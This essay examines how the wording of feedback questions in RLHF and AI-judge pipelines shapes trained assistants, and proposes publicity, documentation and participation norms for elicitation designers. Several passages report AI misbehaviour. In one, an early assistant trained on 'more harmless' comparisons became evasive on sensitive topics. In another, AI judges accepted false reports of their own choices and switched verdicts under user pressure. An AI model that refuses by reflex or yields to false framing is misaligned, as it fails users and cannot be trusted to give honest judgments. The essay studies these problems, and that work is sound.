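# Publicity, documentation and participation norms for framing choices in AI feedback

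## What is framed when people give feedback to an AI system?

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's judgments of how an assistant should behave. People give these judgments by answering questions, such as which of two replies is more helpful, how harmful a reply is from 1 to 10, or whether a proposed rule is a good one. Somebody has to write the questions, pick the scale and lay out the screen. These decisions can change the answers, and therefore the system trained on them.

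Elicitation is the process of getting people to state judgments or preferences, including the questions, options, scales, order and instructions used. A framing is any feature of how a question is presented that can change the answer without changing what is being asked about. The elicitation designer is whoever decides the framing, and may be a laboratory team, a data vendor, a researcher or the organiser of a public consultation.

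### From a comparison to a trained model

The best-known way to use such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already give rough answers to requests. For most requests, nobody can write a formula that picks the best reply, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer. RLHF turns these preferences into a training signal in four steps.

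1. People compare outputs. An annotator, whose job is to compare, rate or label what a model produces, reads a request and two or more replies and marks the better one.
2. The developer combines the judgments. Some developers take one judgment per comparison and move on. For a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five, kept the three that agreed best, threw the comparison out if even those lay more than two points apart, and averaged the rest.
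3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score, so that its scores match the recorded choices.
4. The developer trains the assistant against the reward model. The assistant produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards replies that score well.

The third step usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics. It gives each reply a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at

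P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored reply about a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it about 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula has no term for the question the annotator answered, so, as Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions*, the pipeline treats judgments from different framings and contexts as interchangeable. Any effect the wording had on an answer goes into the score as if it were a quality of the reply.

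### AI judges and rules from the public

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and that of one from a strong language model at under a cent. Developers therefore use models for much of the comparison work. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human judgments for helpfulness and had a language model supply 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. For each comparison, the model received a conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, two replies marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The researchers used the model's probabilities for the two letters as the label. One of the principles favours the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

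With an AI judge, the framing is in the judge's prompt. When Anthropic's researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, the trained model's behaviour seemed to them to improve. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), the judge must pick the "less unacceptable" reply when neither is acceptable, so the data record a preference where a person might have rejected both. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) contains a prompt that casts the judge as an "expert rater" and has it score replies from 1 (completely unhelpful and dishonest) to 10 (extremely helpful and honest), which leaves no obvious score for a helpful lie. Lambert reports that since late 2024 developers have also used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a single request. Another model often writes the rubric, in which case the designer's wording is in the prompt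 used to generate it.

Some developers run public-input processes, in which members of the public propose or judge rules for an AI system instead of judging particular replies. Anthropic's experiment of this kind, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), used principles that people outside the company had drawn up. The organisers frame the question when they put it to the public, and again when they turn the result into instructions that a judge can apply, such as choosing the response that is "least threatening or aggressive". *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that someone must also decide who has a say in the list of rules and how to construct it.

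### One comparison task, decision by decision

A familiar example is the set of instructions OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows the task as annotators saw it. Suppose the request is to summarise a news article about parrots. The annotator sees one summary, rates it from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and answers yes-or-no questions about whether it fails to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate for a customer assistant, gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgment. After doing this for every summary, the annotator ranks them all from best to worst, with ties allowed. OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs (nine replies make 36), dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the rest.

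Almost everything about this task could have been different. The table compares OpenAI's decisions with others, including Anthropic's in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

| What the designer decides | OpenAI's decision | A different decision |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | Helpful, truthful and harmless, weighed together | *Curriculum-RLAIF*: socially acceptable, ethical or inoffensive |
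| Its definition | A definition and sample behaviours for each word | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: largely the workers' own intuitions |
| The options | Four to nine replies to one request | Wang and colleagues: two replies, or "neither response is valid" |
| Whether "no preference" is an option | Yes, through tied ranks | Wang and colleagues: no |
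| The scale | Marks from 1 to 7, then a ranking | Wang and colleagues: six steps, from "much better" one way to "much better" the other |
| The order | Each reply alone, then all together | *Constitutional AI*: both replies at once, as (A) and (B) |
| The examples | Short cases, such as not assuming that "football" means the American game | *Constitutional AI*: complete sample comparisons ahead of the real one |
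| The stated purpose | Helping a user, as a customer assistant would | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: in one task, drawing harmful replies out of the model |

The criterion counts as framing because a developer ultimately wants to know which reply the assistant should give, and asking people which reply is more "helpful" or more "harmless" are different ways of putting that question. OpenAI told annotators to treat helpfulness to the user as most important when they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluations. The same annotator, reading the same replies, could therefore prefer a clear, working answer to a dangerous request under the training instructions and prefer a different reply under the evaluation instructions.

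Anthropic's experience suggests that the wording of instructions to feedback workers can affect how an assistant behaves. For its first assistant, Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmless reply. "I can't answer that" harms nobody, and the assistant became evasive on sensitive subjects. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told workers to choose thoughtful, open replies over evasive ones when the replies were similarly harmless. The harmlessness gap between two of the older models was then much smaller than before. The researchers think the old wording "likely" caused the evasiveness, and they are right to hedge because nobody tested the two wordings side by side. Workers in the earlier project had also been picking the more *harmful* reply at each turn of the conversation, which may have had the same effect, and the later tests used a different workforce.

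Whether annotators can record a tie determines how indifference appears in the data. Wang and colleagues required annotators to lean toward one option, so a combined score of zero in their dataset means that annotators leaned in different directions, which is not the same as several people seeing no difference. The instructions in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) rule out ties even between outputs that are close in harmfulness, so a reader of the rankings cannot tell a large difference from an arbitrary choice.

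Some framing comes from people who are not identified as its designers. Wang and colleagues used annotators recruited by two vendors. One vendor's annotators mostly called a reply "better", while the other's clustered around "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the first vendor had trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts, though the second vendor's requests may also have been easier. Annotators' beliefs about the system also affect their feedback. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared clips of a simulated self-driving car, and their preferences changed when videos primed them to think the car was more or less capable.

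### Preferences that people form while answering

Wording matters more when annotators don't already know what they prefer, and psychologists have argued for half a century that people often don't. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a poor chance of a large win. Many chose the first bet but then put a higher price on the second. Choosing and pricing should reveal the same preference, but they gave opposite results. Similarly, an annotator who rates replies one at a time and then ranks them may give ratings that conflict with the ranking.

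Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave two groups the same choice in different words. Both groups were asked to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. The first group read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. The second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

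Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, drew the general lesson that people often form a preference when they are asked for one, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. They form this constructed preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, and the question affects which ones do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a constructed preference from a non-attitude, which is an answer that a person gives out of cooperation or embarrassment with no preference behind it. A constructed preference reflects partly what the person cares about and partly the question.

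Wu tested this idea in RLHF. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page where they gave their reasons showed the reply they had *rejected*, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", although it was wrong. The result is consistent with the view that annotators construct their reasons on the spot, but it does not show that they had no preference to begin with, since people can lose track of a choice that they meant when they made it. Some explanations matched the original choice, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and the page did not let them see the two replies together again.

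### Why no wording is neutral, and where that stops mattering

The argument against neutral elicitation has three premises. First, a designer must choose some wording. Even an empty text box is a format, and Conitzer and colleagues observe that training methods at the time of their writing could not readily use free-text answers. Second, different wordings at least sometimes produce different answers. Third, when people form a preference while answering, they have no earlier preference that could show which answer was the true one. Whoever picks the wording therefore partly picks the answer, and cannot justify that choice by saying that it measures the preference more accurately. Kanwal and Tran (2026) state this conclusion in *Constructive Alignment*, where they call elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation".

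Asking for feedback in many wordings and averaging the answers can make the result depend less on any one wording, but the designer still chooses which wordings to include and how often each appears. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, and Anthropic found that rotating among 16 principles made its reward model more robust than using a single one. But if none of those principles had mentioned evasiveness, averaging over them would not have introduced that consideration.

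Even if no wording is neutral, some wordings are better than others, because a designer can fix a confusing or misleading question without knowing anyone's true preference. More importantly, the argument's third premise fails wherever people have a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences in many comparisons where one reply is plainly better, and see instability as a problem in judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice. Similarly, in Wu's tests, AI judges were more likely to go along with a false report of their own choice when their original preference had been weak.

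High agreement among annotators is only partly reassuring. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they calculated it after removing outlying judgments and the comparisons that divided people most. Annotators will give the same answer about whether a summary describes the parrots correctly under almost any sensible wording of the question, but the wording may change their answers about whether an assistant should help, refuse or gently argue with someone who asks for risky advice. A developer cannot leave that second question out of training just because the answers are unstable.

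### Three norms for the people who write the questions

If no wording is neutral, designers need to be held to some other standard, and three norms have been proposed. The publicity condition requires designers to use only framings they could defend if they disclosed both the framing and their reasons for it. The elicitation documentation norm requires them to publish what they asked, how they worded and displayed it, why, and which alternatives they tried. The participation norm lets the affected public, including people who don't use the system, help write the questions.

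Transparency means that outsiders can find out what a developer decided and why. Legitimacy is distinct from transparency and has two senses. A decision has normative legitimacy if those who made it had the right to do so and the people affected have reason to accept it even when they disagree. It has perceived legitimacy if people consider it rightful, which surveys and experiments can measure. A company could be entirely transparent about its annotator instructions by publishing every word of them, and still have no right to decide what "harmless" means for everyone else.

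## How much does the wording change what a model learns?

Following norms for writing questions takes time and money, so they are only worth having if wording affects the trained model. Wording affects the model only if it changes people's answers and the change remains after a developer combines thousands of answers into a reward model.

### What a changed answer does to the reward

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to fast for five days. Reply A gives instructions with some warnings, and reply B urges the user to see a doctor first. 60% of annotators choose A when asked "Which reply is more helpful?", but 45% do when asked "Which reply should the assistant give?" These percentages are invented, but developers do the same calculation with real ones.

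Run backwards, the Bradley–Terry formula turns P, the share of people who choose A, into a reward gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

With the "helpful" wording the gap is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or +0.41, and training favours A. With the "should" wording it is ln(0.45 / 0.55), or −0.20, and training favours B. If the developer pools equal numbers of both judgments, 52.5% of them are for A and the gap is about +0.10. Training favours A whenever more than a third of the pooled judgments use the "helpful" wording, so the developer's choice of mix determines which option it favours.

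Training can magnify a small gap between the scores of replies A and B. Developers usually reward high-scoring replies and penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. If training balances the two optimally, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty's strength. The table assumes β = 0.1 and a model that was equally likely to give either reply before training.

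| Judgments used | Annotators choosing A | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More helpful" | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |
| "Should give" | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| Equal mix | 52.5% | +0.10 | 73% |

Real training falls short of this ideal, and a reward model learns from many comparisons at once. If a wording affects only one comparison, the others will dilute its effect. But if it nudges people towards cautious replies in thousands of comparisons, nothing in the data distinguishes its effect from a general preference for caution.

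### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that, in their judgment, asked for the same thing in different words, and compared each annotator's two ratings. In 16.7% of cases, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

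| Pair of requests | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average rating, one wording and the other |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging a reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |

The averages matter more than the 16.7%. More than a fifth of annotators changed their answers a lot on the app requests, but in both directions, so the average barely changed. A developer who used only the average would have lost little. On the reactor requests, the average differed by 15 points between wordings, so a developer would have learned something different from each.

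There are only three pairs, and someone could dispute whether they are equivalent. One Goldman Sachs request is about senior executives in general and the other is about the chief executive. An annotator might reasonably think that a person who wants to "maximize reactor power output" has less sinister aims than one who wants to ignore alarms. More importantly for elicitation designers, the requests were reworded but the question about them stayed the same. The result shows that harm judgments can be sensitive to wording, but it doesn't measure the effect of rewriting an annotator's instructions.

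Some of the change would also have happened without any rewording. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people who repeatedly answered the same controversial moral scenarios changed 10–18% of their answers. PluriHarms annotators never rated an identical request twice, so there is no way to tell how much of the 16.7% is ordinary wavering.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own framing survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests. The average ratings differed by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of them. Only two participants (about 13%) ever gave ratings 15 or more points apart, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average difference. I would treat the survey as a pilot at most.

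### Four kinds of answer

Besides non-attitudes and constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues describe two more kinds of response that could explain why one person would give such different answers. Their main examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored replies from language models. In each example, the same person scored an identical reply more than once.

- An example of a non-attitude is one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers would discard such answers or give them little weight.
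- An example of a constructed preference is one person's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Here the researchers would improve the elicitation and interpret the answers with caution.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task or from an annotator who misunderstands it. A model that merely repeated the user's question received 47 and 1 from the same person. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
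- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may still waver. Someone scored a model's agreement with a political statement at 63 and 85. The researchers would train on answers like these.

They put 25 of 44 inconsistent cases in the first category, 14 in the second, four in the third and one in the last. These figures don't show how common each kind is in ordinary feedback, because the researchers chose cases whose scores were at least 15 points apart. They also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classed every greeting as a non-attitude.

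The distinction is still useful because better wording can't fix everything. It may help someone who is torn between balance and evasiveness, but it won't give people a deep view about "Hi there!". Repeating a question also won't reveal that annotators interpret it differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may still answer with perfect consistency.

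### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, varied the question itself. Participants learned a simple delivery game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing points for moving and gaining them for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. Because the researchers had taught everyone the same scoring rules, they knew what participants were supposed to value, which nobody knows in ordinary feedback on an AI assistant.

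Even with the rules fixed, "Which path do you prefer?" has more than one sensible reading. Someone could prefer the route that has earned more points so far, a total the researchers call partial return. Or they could prefer the route with less regret, which measures how far the moves fall short of the best available ones. A route that picks up coins while heading away from the goal may have earned more points but also have more regret. In versions of the game that involve chance, the researchers also considered a third reading, which adds the vehicle's prospects at the end of the route to the points already earned.

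An RLHF algorithm has to assume one of these readings. The probability of choosing one route over another depends on the difference in partial return under one assumption and on the difference in regret under another. If people answer according to a different reading, the algorithm will learn the wrong rewards even though their answers are sensible.

The researchers tried to push people towards a chosen reading in three ways, each time comparing them with a control group:

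- Showing people each route's points or regret worked for both readings, with p < 0.01, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. The groups had 39 to 43 people.
- Training people to judge by points or by regret also worked for both, again with p < 0.01, in groups of ten. When people trained on one game and then judged another, the effect remained significant for points but disappeared for regret. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out.
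- Changing only the question moved answers towards the intended reading, but the effect was statistically significant only for particular readings in particular versions of the game.

Rewording the question had some effect, but a less reliable one than training people or showing them extra information. This matters for anyone who wants to regulate the wording of questions, because annotators' prior training may shape their answers more than the question does. I would be careful about applying the result to chatbots, because the researchers note that most feedback on language models concerns a single reply, where the differences between these readings largely disappear. They expect their methods to matter more for longer tasks.

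Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as a tool. They want people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes they will, so that it learns more accurately what people value. This often worked. But when they trained people to judge by points, the learned behaviour was comparatively poor, even though the answers matched the assumed model better. A closer match therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, even in a game where the right result is known.

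### Swapped choices and AI judges

In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, participants' choices were swapped and they explained choices they hadn't made. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of the swaps, so it is risky to rely on annotators to report when something about the task has distorted their answers. But the wording of the question never changed, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often a new wording would change a choice.

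Wu also tested fifteen AI judges, all from 2025 or earlier. Each judge chose between two replies and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked it for preferring the *other* reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine judges accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

Some of the better results depended on the judges seeing the reasons they had given earlier. When Wu let them state only a choice in the first round, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, accepted a false account of its choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Four of the fifteen judges became significantly more likely to accept the false account, while six still almost never did. Pressure had a much larger effect. When the message reported the choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and asked the judge to reconsider,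 the median judge switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen judges because a coding error had mixed pressure with false reports for the other two.

Newer judges may do better. But a leading phrase in a judge's prompt is a bigger problem than one careless annotator, because a developer may use the same prompt for hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and the phrase would bias them all in the same direction.

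Checking that a judge is consistent gives only limited protection. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained to argue about moral questions. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% afterwards. But on a separate test, the model accepted the user's framing slightly more often after training, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. A developer who had tested only the effect of option order would have concluded that the model had become harder to sway.

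### Do framing effects average out?

I think collecting a lot of data cancels out some of the errors people make when they give feedback, but not the ones that matter here.

If annotators answering the fasting question with its "helpful" wording lose attention and reverse a random 20% of their choices, the share choosing A falls from 60% to 56%, and the reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A still wins, and collecting more data makes the developer more certain that A is preferred. Random reversals can't make B win unless they affect more than half of the choices.

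When a wording pushes people in one direction, collecting more answers only makes the developer more confident in a result that depends on the wording. The 45% for A in the "should" version has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 answers and about one point with 10,000.

Wu provides evidence for both halves of this. Wu reversed some of the recorded choices in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Reversing a random 10% reduced one model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, which is what we would expect if the "noise" reply were right. Reversing a random 30% changed about 20% of that model's preferences, but reversing the 30% with the smallest reward gaps changed 40%.

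Wording is also most likely to decide the answer in close comparisons. If 80% of people prefer A, a 15-point drop still leaves A with 65%, and the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62 without changing sign. The same drop from 60% leaves A with 45%, so B wins. Wu's test was much harsher than any realistic change of wording, because it reversed every close comparison. It shows that concentrated errors can do more damage than scattered ones, but it doesn't show that framing does that much damage.

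Ghafouri and colleagues argue that real annotators' errors do tend in one direction. For each PluriHarms annotator, they measured how much the ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, and compared this with the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. The less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix's simulated five-person panels, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half judged them and for 11 when only the less consistent half did, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two.

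This is the most striking number in the paper, but it is weaker evidence about wording than it looks. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme will have varied ratings, and may count as inconsistent. The filter also changes who judges, while the wording of the question stays the same. The result does show that a developer can't assume inconsistent annotators have the same average view as everyone else. The researchers accept that it is still unknown whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

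A better statistical model can't correct for framing on its own, contrary to a more sophisticated version of the "noise" reply, which would add a term for the wording and estimate it from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that extra parameters aren't enough because the four kinds of response need different treatment. More basically, if everyone saw the "helpful" wording, the data contain only the +0.41, and no calculation can divide it into a preference and a wording effect. If half the annotators saw each wording, the developer can learn that the two gaps differ by 0.61, but not which gap, or which point between them, to train on. Assuming that the two wording effects cancel gives about +0.10. That may be sensible, but the assumption is the designer's rather than the annotators'.

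Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the problem either. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons set aside from its training dataset. If annotators answered the same question for the training and test comparisons, learning the effect of the wording will improve the model's predictions on the test. To see the effect, a developer has to ask again in different words, on at least a sample of the data. Simply repeating questions is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

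The case for norms therefore rests on close and contested comparisons, where a modest but consistent effect of wording can decide which behaviour training rewards. There is decent evidence that such effects exist, but little evidence of how large they are for AI assistants. Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Wu trained a language model on two wordings of the same question.

### Choices made before anyone answers

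Wording is also only one way a designer can influence the result. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) considers systems that learn a moral policy from people's votes on hypothetical dilemmas. It identifies three choices developers make before voting starts: which features of a case people vote on (feature scoping), whose votes count (voter sampling), and how the dilemma is put to voters (question framing).

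Developers might ask people to vote on how a system should help a hospital allocate scarce beds. If the developers leave out whether patients have young children, voters can't give that fact any weight, no matter how many people vote or how many wordings the developers try. If the developers recruit mostly young adults, even a perfectly worded question about age may produce a policy that older patients would reject.

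## What does a publicity condition ask of the people who write the questions?

Designers can't avoid influencing people's answers, but the publicity condition asks them to avoid influences they would have to hide. Philosophers developed this idea for governments long before anyone trained an AI system, and they also found most of its problems.

### Kant's test and Sidgwick's secret

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known version of the publicity condition in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the rule someone acts on. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this rule, small states would unite against it and rival powers would compete for the neighbour, so the plan would fail.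 Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign that the rule was unjust.

The test shows that a rule is wrong if it can't work once disclosed, but passing the test doesn't show that a rule is right, because people with enough power don't need to hide their rules. In another of Kant's examples, a ruler can announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion without weakening himself. Similarly, a developer that dominates its market might lose few users by admitting that its annotator instructions favour its own interests.

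The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) notes that Kant seems to have an ideal, rational public in mind, but his examples depend on how real neighbours and subjects would react. This is a difficulty because real people sometimes oppose a fair rule or put up with an unfair one.

Henry Sidgwick defended secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produce, and he thought some actions do good only while they are rare. For example, a lie may occasionally do more good than harm, but if everyone openly accepted this, the general feeling against lying would fade and people would lie in the wrong cases. He concluded that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

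An elicitation designer could easily persuade themselves of a similar view. Suppose they believe annotators give too little weight to rare but severe harms, and they reword a question to correct for this. If the annotators found out, some might compensate in the other direction, which would make the answers worse. The designer concludes that it is better for everyone if the annotators don't know about the change.

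The philosopher David Luban (1996) had a good reply to arguments of this kind. Even if most people judge badly, leaders have no reason to overrule them in secret unless the leaders judge better, and whether they do depends on how they got their positions. Companies presumably hire elicitation designers for their skill in machine learning or survey research, which is little reason to trust their view of how much risk a stranger should take.

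### Which secrets are harmless?

Some secrecy is acceptable. Police who plan to raid a gang can't announce the date, but they can announce that they sometimes carry out raids without warning. Good annotation often needs the same kind of secrecy. People who compare a company's new model with a rival's shouldn't know which model wrote which reply, and check questions catch careless annotators only if nobody can recognise them. A designer can still say publicly that the task hides the models' names and includes checks, though Sidgwick would have hidden the general policy as well.

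Whether a rule passes Kant's test therefore depends on how generally someone states it, and Luban saw that this can let through rules that should fail. He imagined courts that aim to keep the peace but do it best when people think their aim is justice. The courts can't announce that they encourage this mistake. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials could publish a more general rule, which lets them pursue one legitimate goal by letting people believe they are pursuing another. A company could use the same reasoning to excuse telling annotators that it wants helpful replies when it really wants replies that keep people subscribed. It could even publish a rule as general as "we word our questions to get the best results", which wouldn't rule out any wording.

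It is also unclear why a plan that fails when people hear about it must be unjust. Luban suggested that the failure counts against the plan only if the people who cause it act at least partly for good moral reasons. If annotators learn which questions are checks and stop paying attention to the rest, that doesn't make the checks unfair. But if they refuse to answer a question because the company chose it to produce a profitable result, their refusal counts against the company's choice.

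### From principles of justice to nudges

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made publicity a condition on a society's basic principles. People choosing those principles must assume that everyone will know them. In later work he argued that people who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that free and equal citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. For example, a citizen may oppose abortion on religious grounds in her own life, but on Rawls's view she needs a different kind of reason to support a law against it. This requirement partly specifies what it means to "defend" a choice, which Kant's test does not.

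Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned Rawls's condition into a rule for individual policies. Their book *Nudge* (2008) recommends changing how people encounter a choice, for example by putting fruit at eye level, without removing options or significantly changing prices. They held that a government should adopt a policy only if it is able and willing to justify it publicly to its citizens. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, quote two reasons that Thaler and Sunstein gave for this. A government that adopts a policy it can't defend would face embarrassment or worse if the policy came to light, and it treats its citizens as tools. The second reason applies even if nobody is likely to find out about the policy, unlike the first.

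Thaler and Sunstein also argued that opposing nudges is a "literal non-starter", since every arrangement of a cafeteria influences what people eat. Someone who claims that no wording is neutral could make the same argument about questions. Hansen and Jespersen accept that influence is unavoidable but deny that this justifies deliberate influence. They observe that everyone dies eventually, but that this doesn't justify killing anyone. A designer who knows that two wordings produce different answers has to justify choosing one over the other, even though they had to choose something.

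### A version that designers could use

To apply the condition to elicitation, a designer could write a short statement for each important framing:

> We asked this question rather than these alternatives. We expected it to move answers in this direction. We chose it for this reason.

The framing fails if publishing the statement would defeat the purpose of collecting the answers, because people would have good reason to distrust the answers or refuse to take part. It also fails if the people affected couldn't reasonably be expected to accept the designer's reason for it. The statement has to name the alternatives and the expected direction, so "the best results" is too vague to count as an answer. But the designer doesn't have to reveal which questions are checks.

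How demanding this is depends partly on whether the designer must publish the statement or only be able to. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, call these actual and hypothetical disclosure. Hypothetical disclosure takes little effort, but it leaves designers to judge whether they have met the condition. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) argued that governments should actually tell people about attempts to shape their choices, even if this makes the attempts less effective. Luban thought the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that they would be made public.

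Actual disclosure might also change how designers think. John Stuart Mill believed that people who expect to account for an action decide beforehand what they will say, and avoid what they can't defend at all. The political theorist Jon Elster added that even hypocrites improve, because someone who presents self-interest as principle in public has to stick to the principle later. But Daniel Naurin (2004) found that industry lobbyists in the European Union tended to appeal to self-interest more in public than in private. Publicity can also make people reluctant to change their minds, which is why Elster wanted the drafters of constitutions to discuss proposals in private committees and then debate them openly. A laboratory could similarly let its staff try out bad wordings in private, then publish the final choice with its reasons.

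A publicity condition also has to specify how detailed the disclosure must be. The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguished between disclosing a *type* of influence and disclosing each *token*, or instance, of it. "We sometimes remind annotators about safety" discloses a type, while identifying the sentence that did so in a particular question discloses a token. Bovens thought a watchful person should be able to notice every token, though he didn't require everyone to do so.

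Annotators often can't meet that standard, however watchful they are. De Marco and Douglas separate three kinds of fact about a nudge: what is in front of the person, what effect it tends to have, and that somebody put it there to have that effect. An annotator who sees only one wording knows only the first, and would need to see the alternatives to suspect the other two.

A publicity condition also has to specify who must find the framing defensible. When a government nudges its citizens, the people it influences are usually the ones who live with the result, but in AI feedback these are mostly different people. An annotator may not care that a question favours refusals, but a user who later needs an answer might. Mill faced a similar problem with elections in which women couldn't vote, and argued that voters were answerable to non-voters too. By the same reasoning, a framing should be defensible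 to everyone the system affects. This is the most demanding version of the condition and the hardest to apply, because nobody can be sure what such a large and varied group would accept.

A designer can be willing to defend a framing without being able to, as Kant's ruler is with his threats. A company might instead have a good reason for a wording but refuse to publish it because competitors would copy the task. Thaler and Sunstein's rule excludes any policy that its maker is unwilling or unable to defend. For elicitation, ability matters more, since a shameless designer can be willing to defend anything. But willingness still matters, because if a designer never gives their good reasons, everyone else has to take them on trust.

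### Three ways to ask about the same replies

Here are three invented ways to ask annotators about the five-day fast, where reply A gives instructions and reply B urges the user to see a doctor first.

| Wording | The designer's reason |
|---|---|
| "Which reply should the assistant give? Consider both what the user asked for and what could happen if they follow the reply." | The developer has to weigh both considerations, so annotators should as well. |
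| "Which reply avoids a needless lecture?" | In a trial, this wording produced the most votes for A, and the company expects replies like A to keep more subscribers. It plans to report that people preferred A. |
| "Some people who fast for five days become seriously ill. Which reply should the assistant give?" | Annotators who read hundreds of replies a day may forget about rare but serious harms. |

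The question that mentions both considerations passes the publicity condition. Annotators who learn why it mentions both have no reason to answer differently, and people who want instructions can accept it as readily as people who worry about safety. It still isn't neutral. Mentioning the user's request first might favour A, for example, so a careful designer would reverse the order for half of the annotators.

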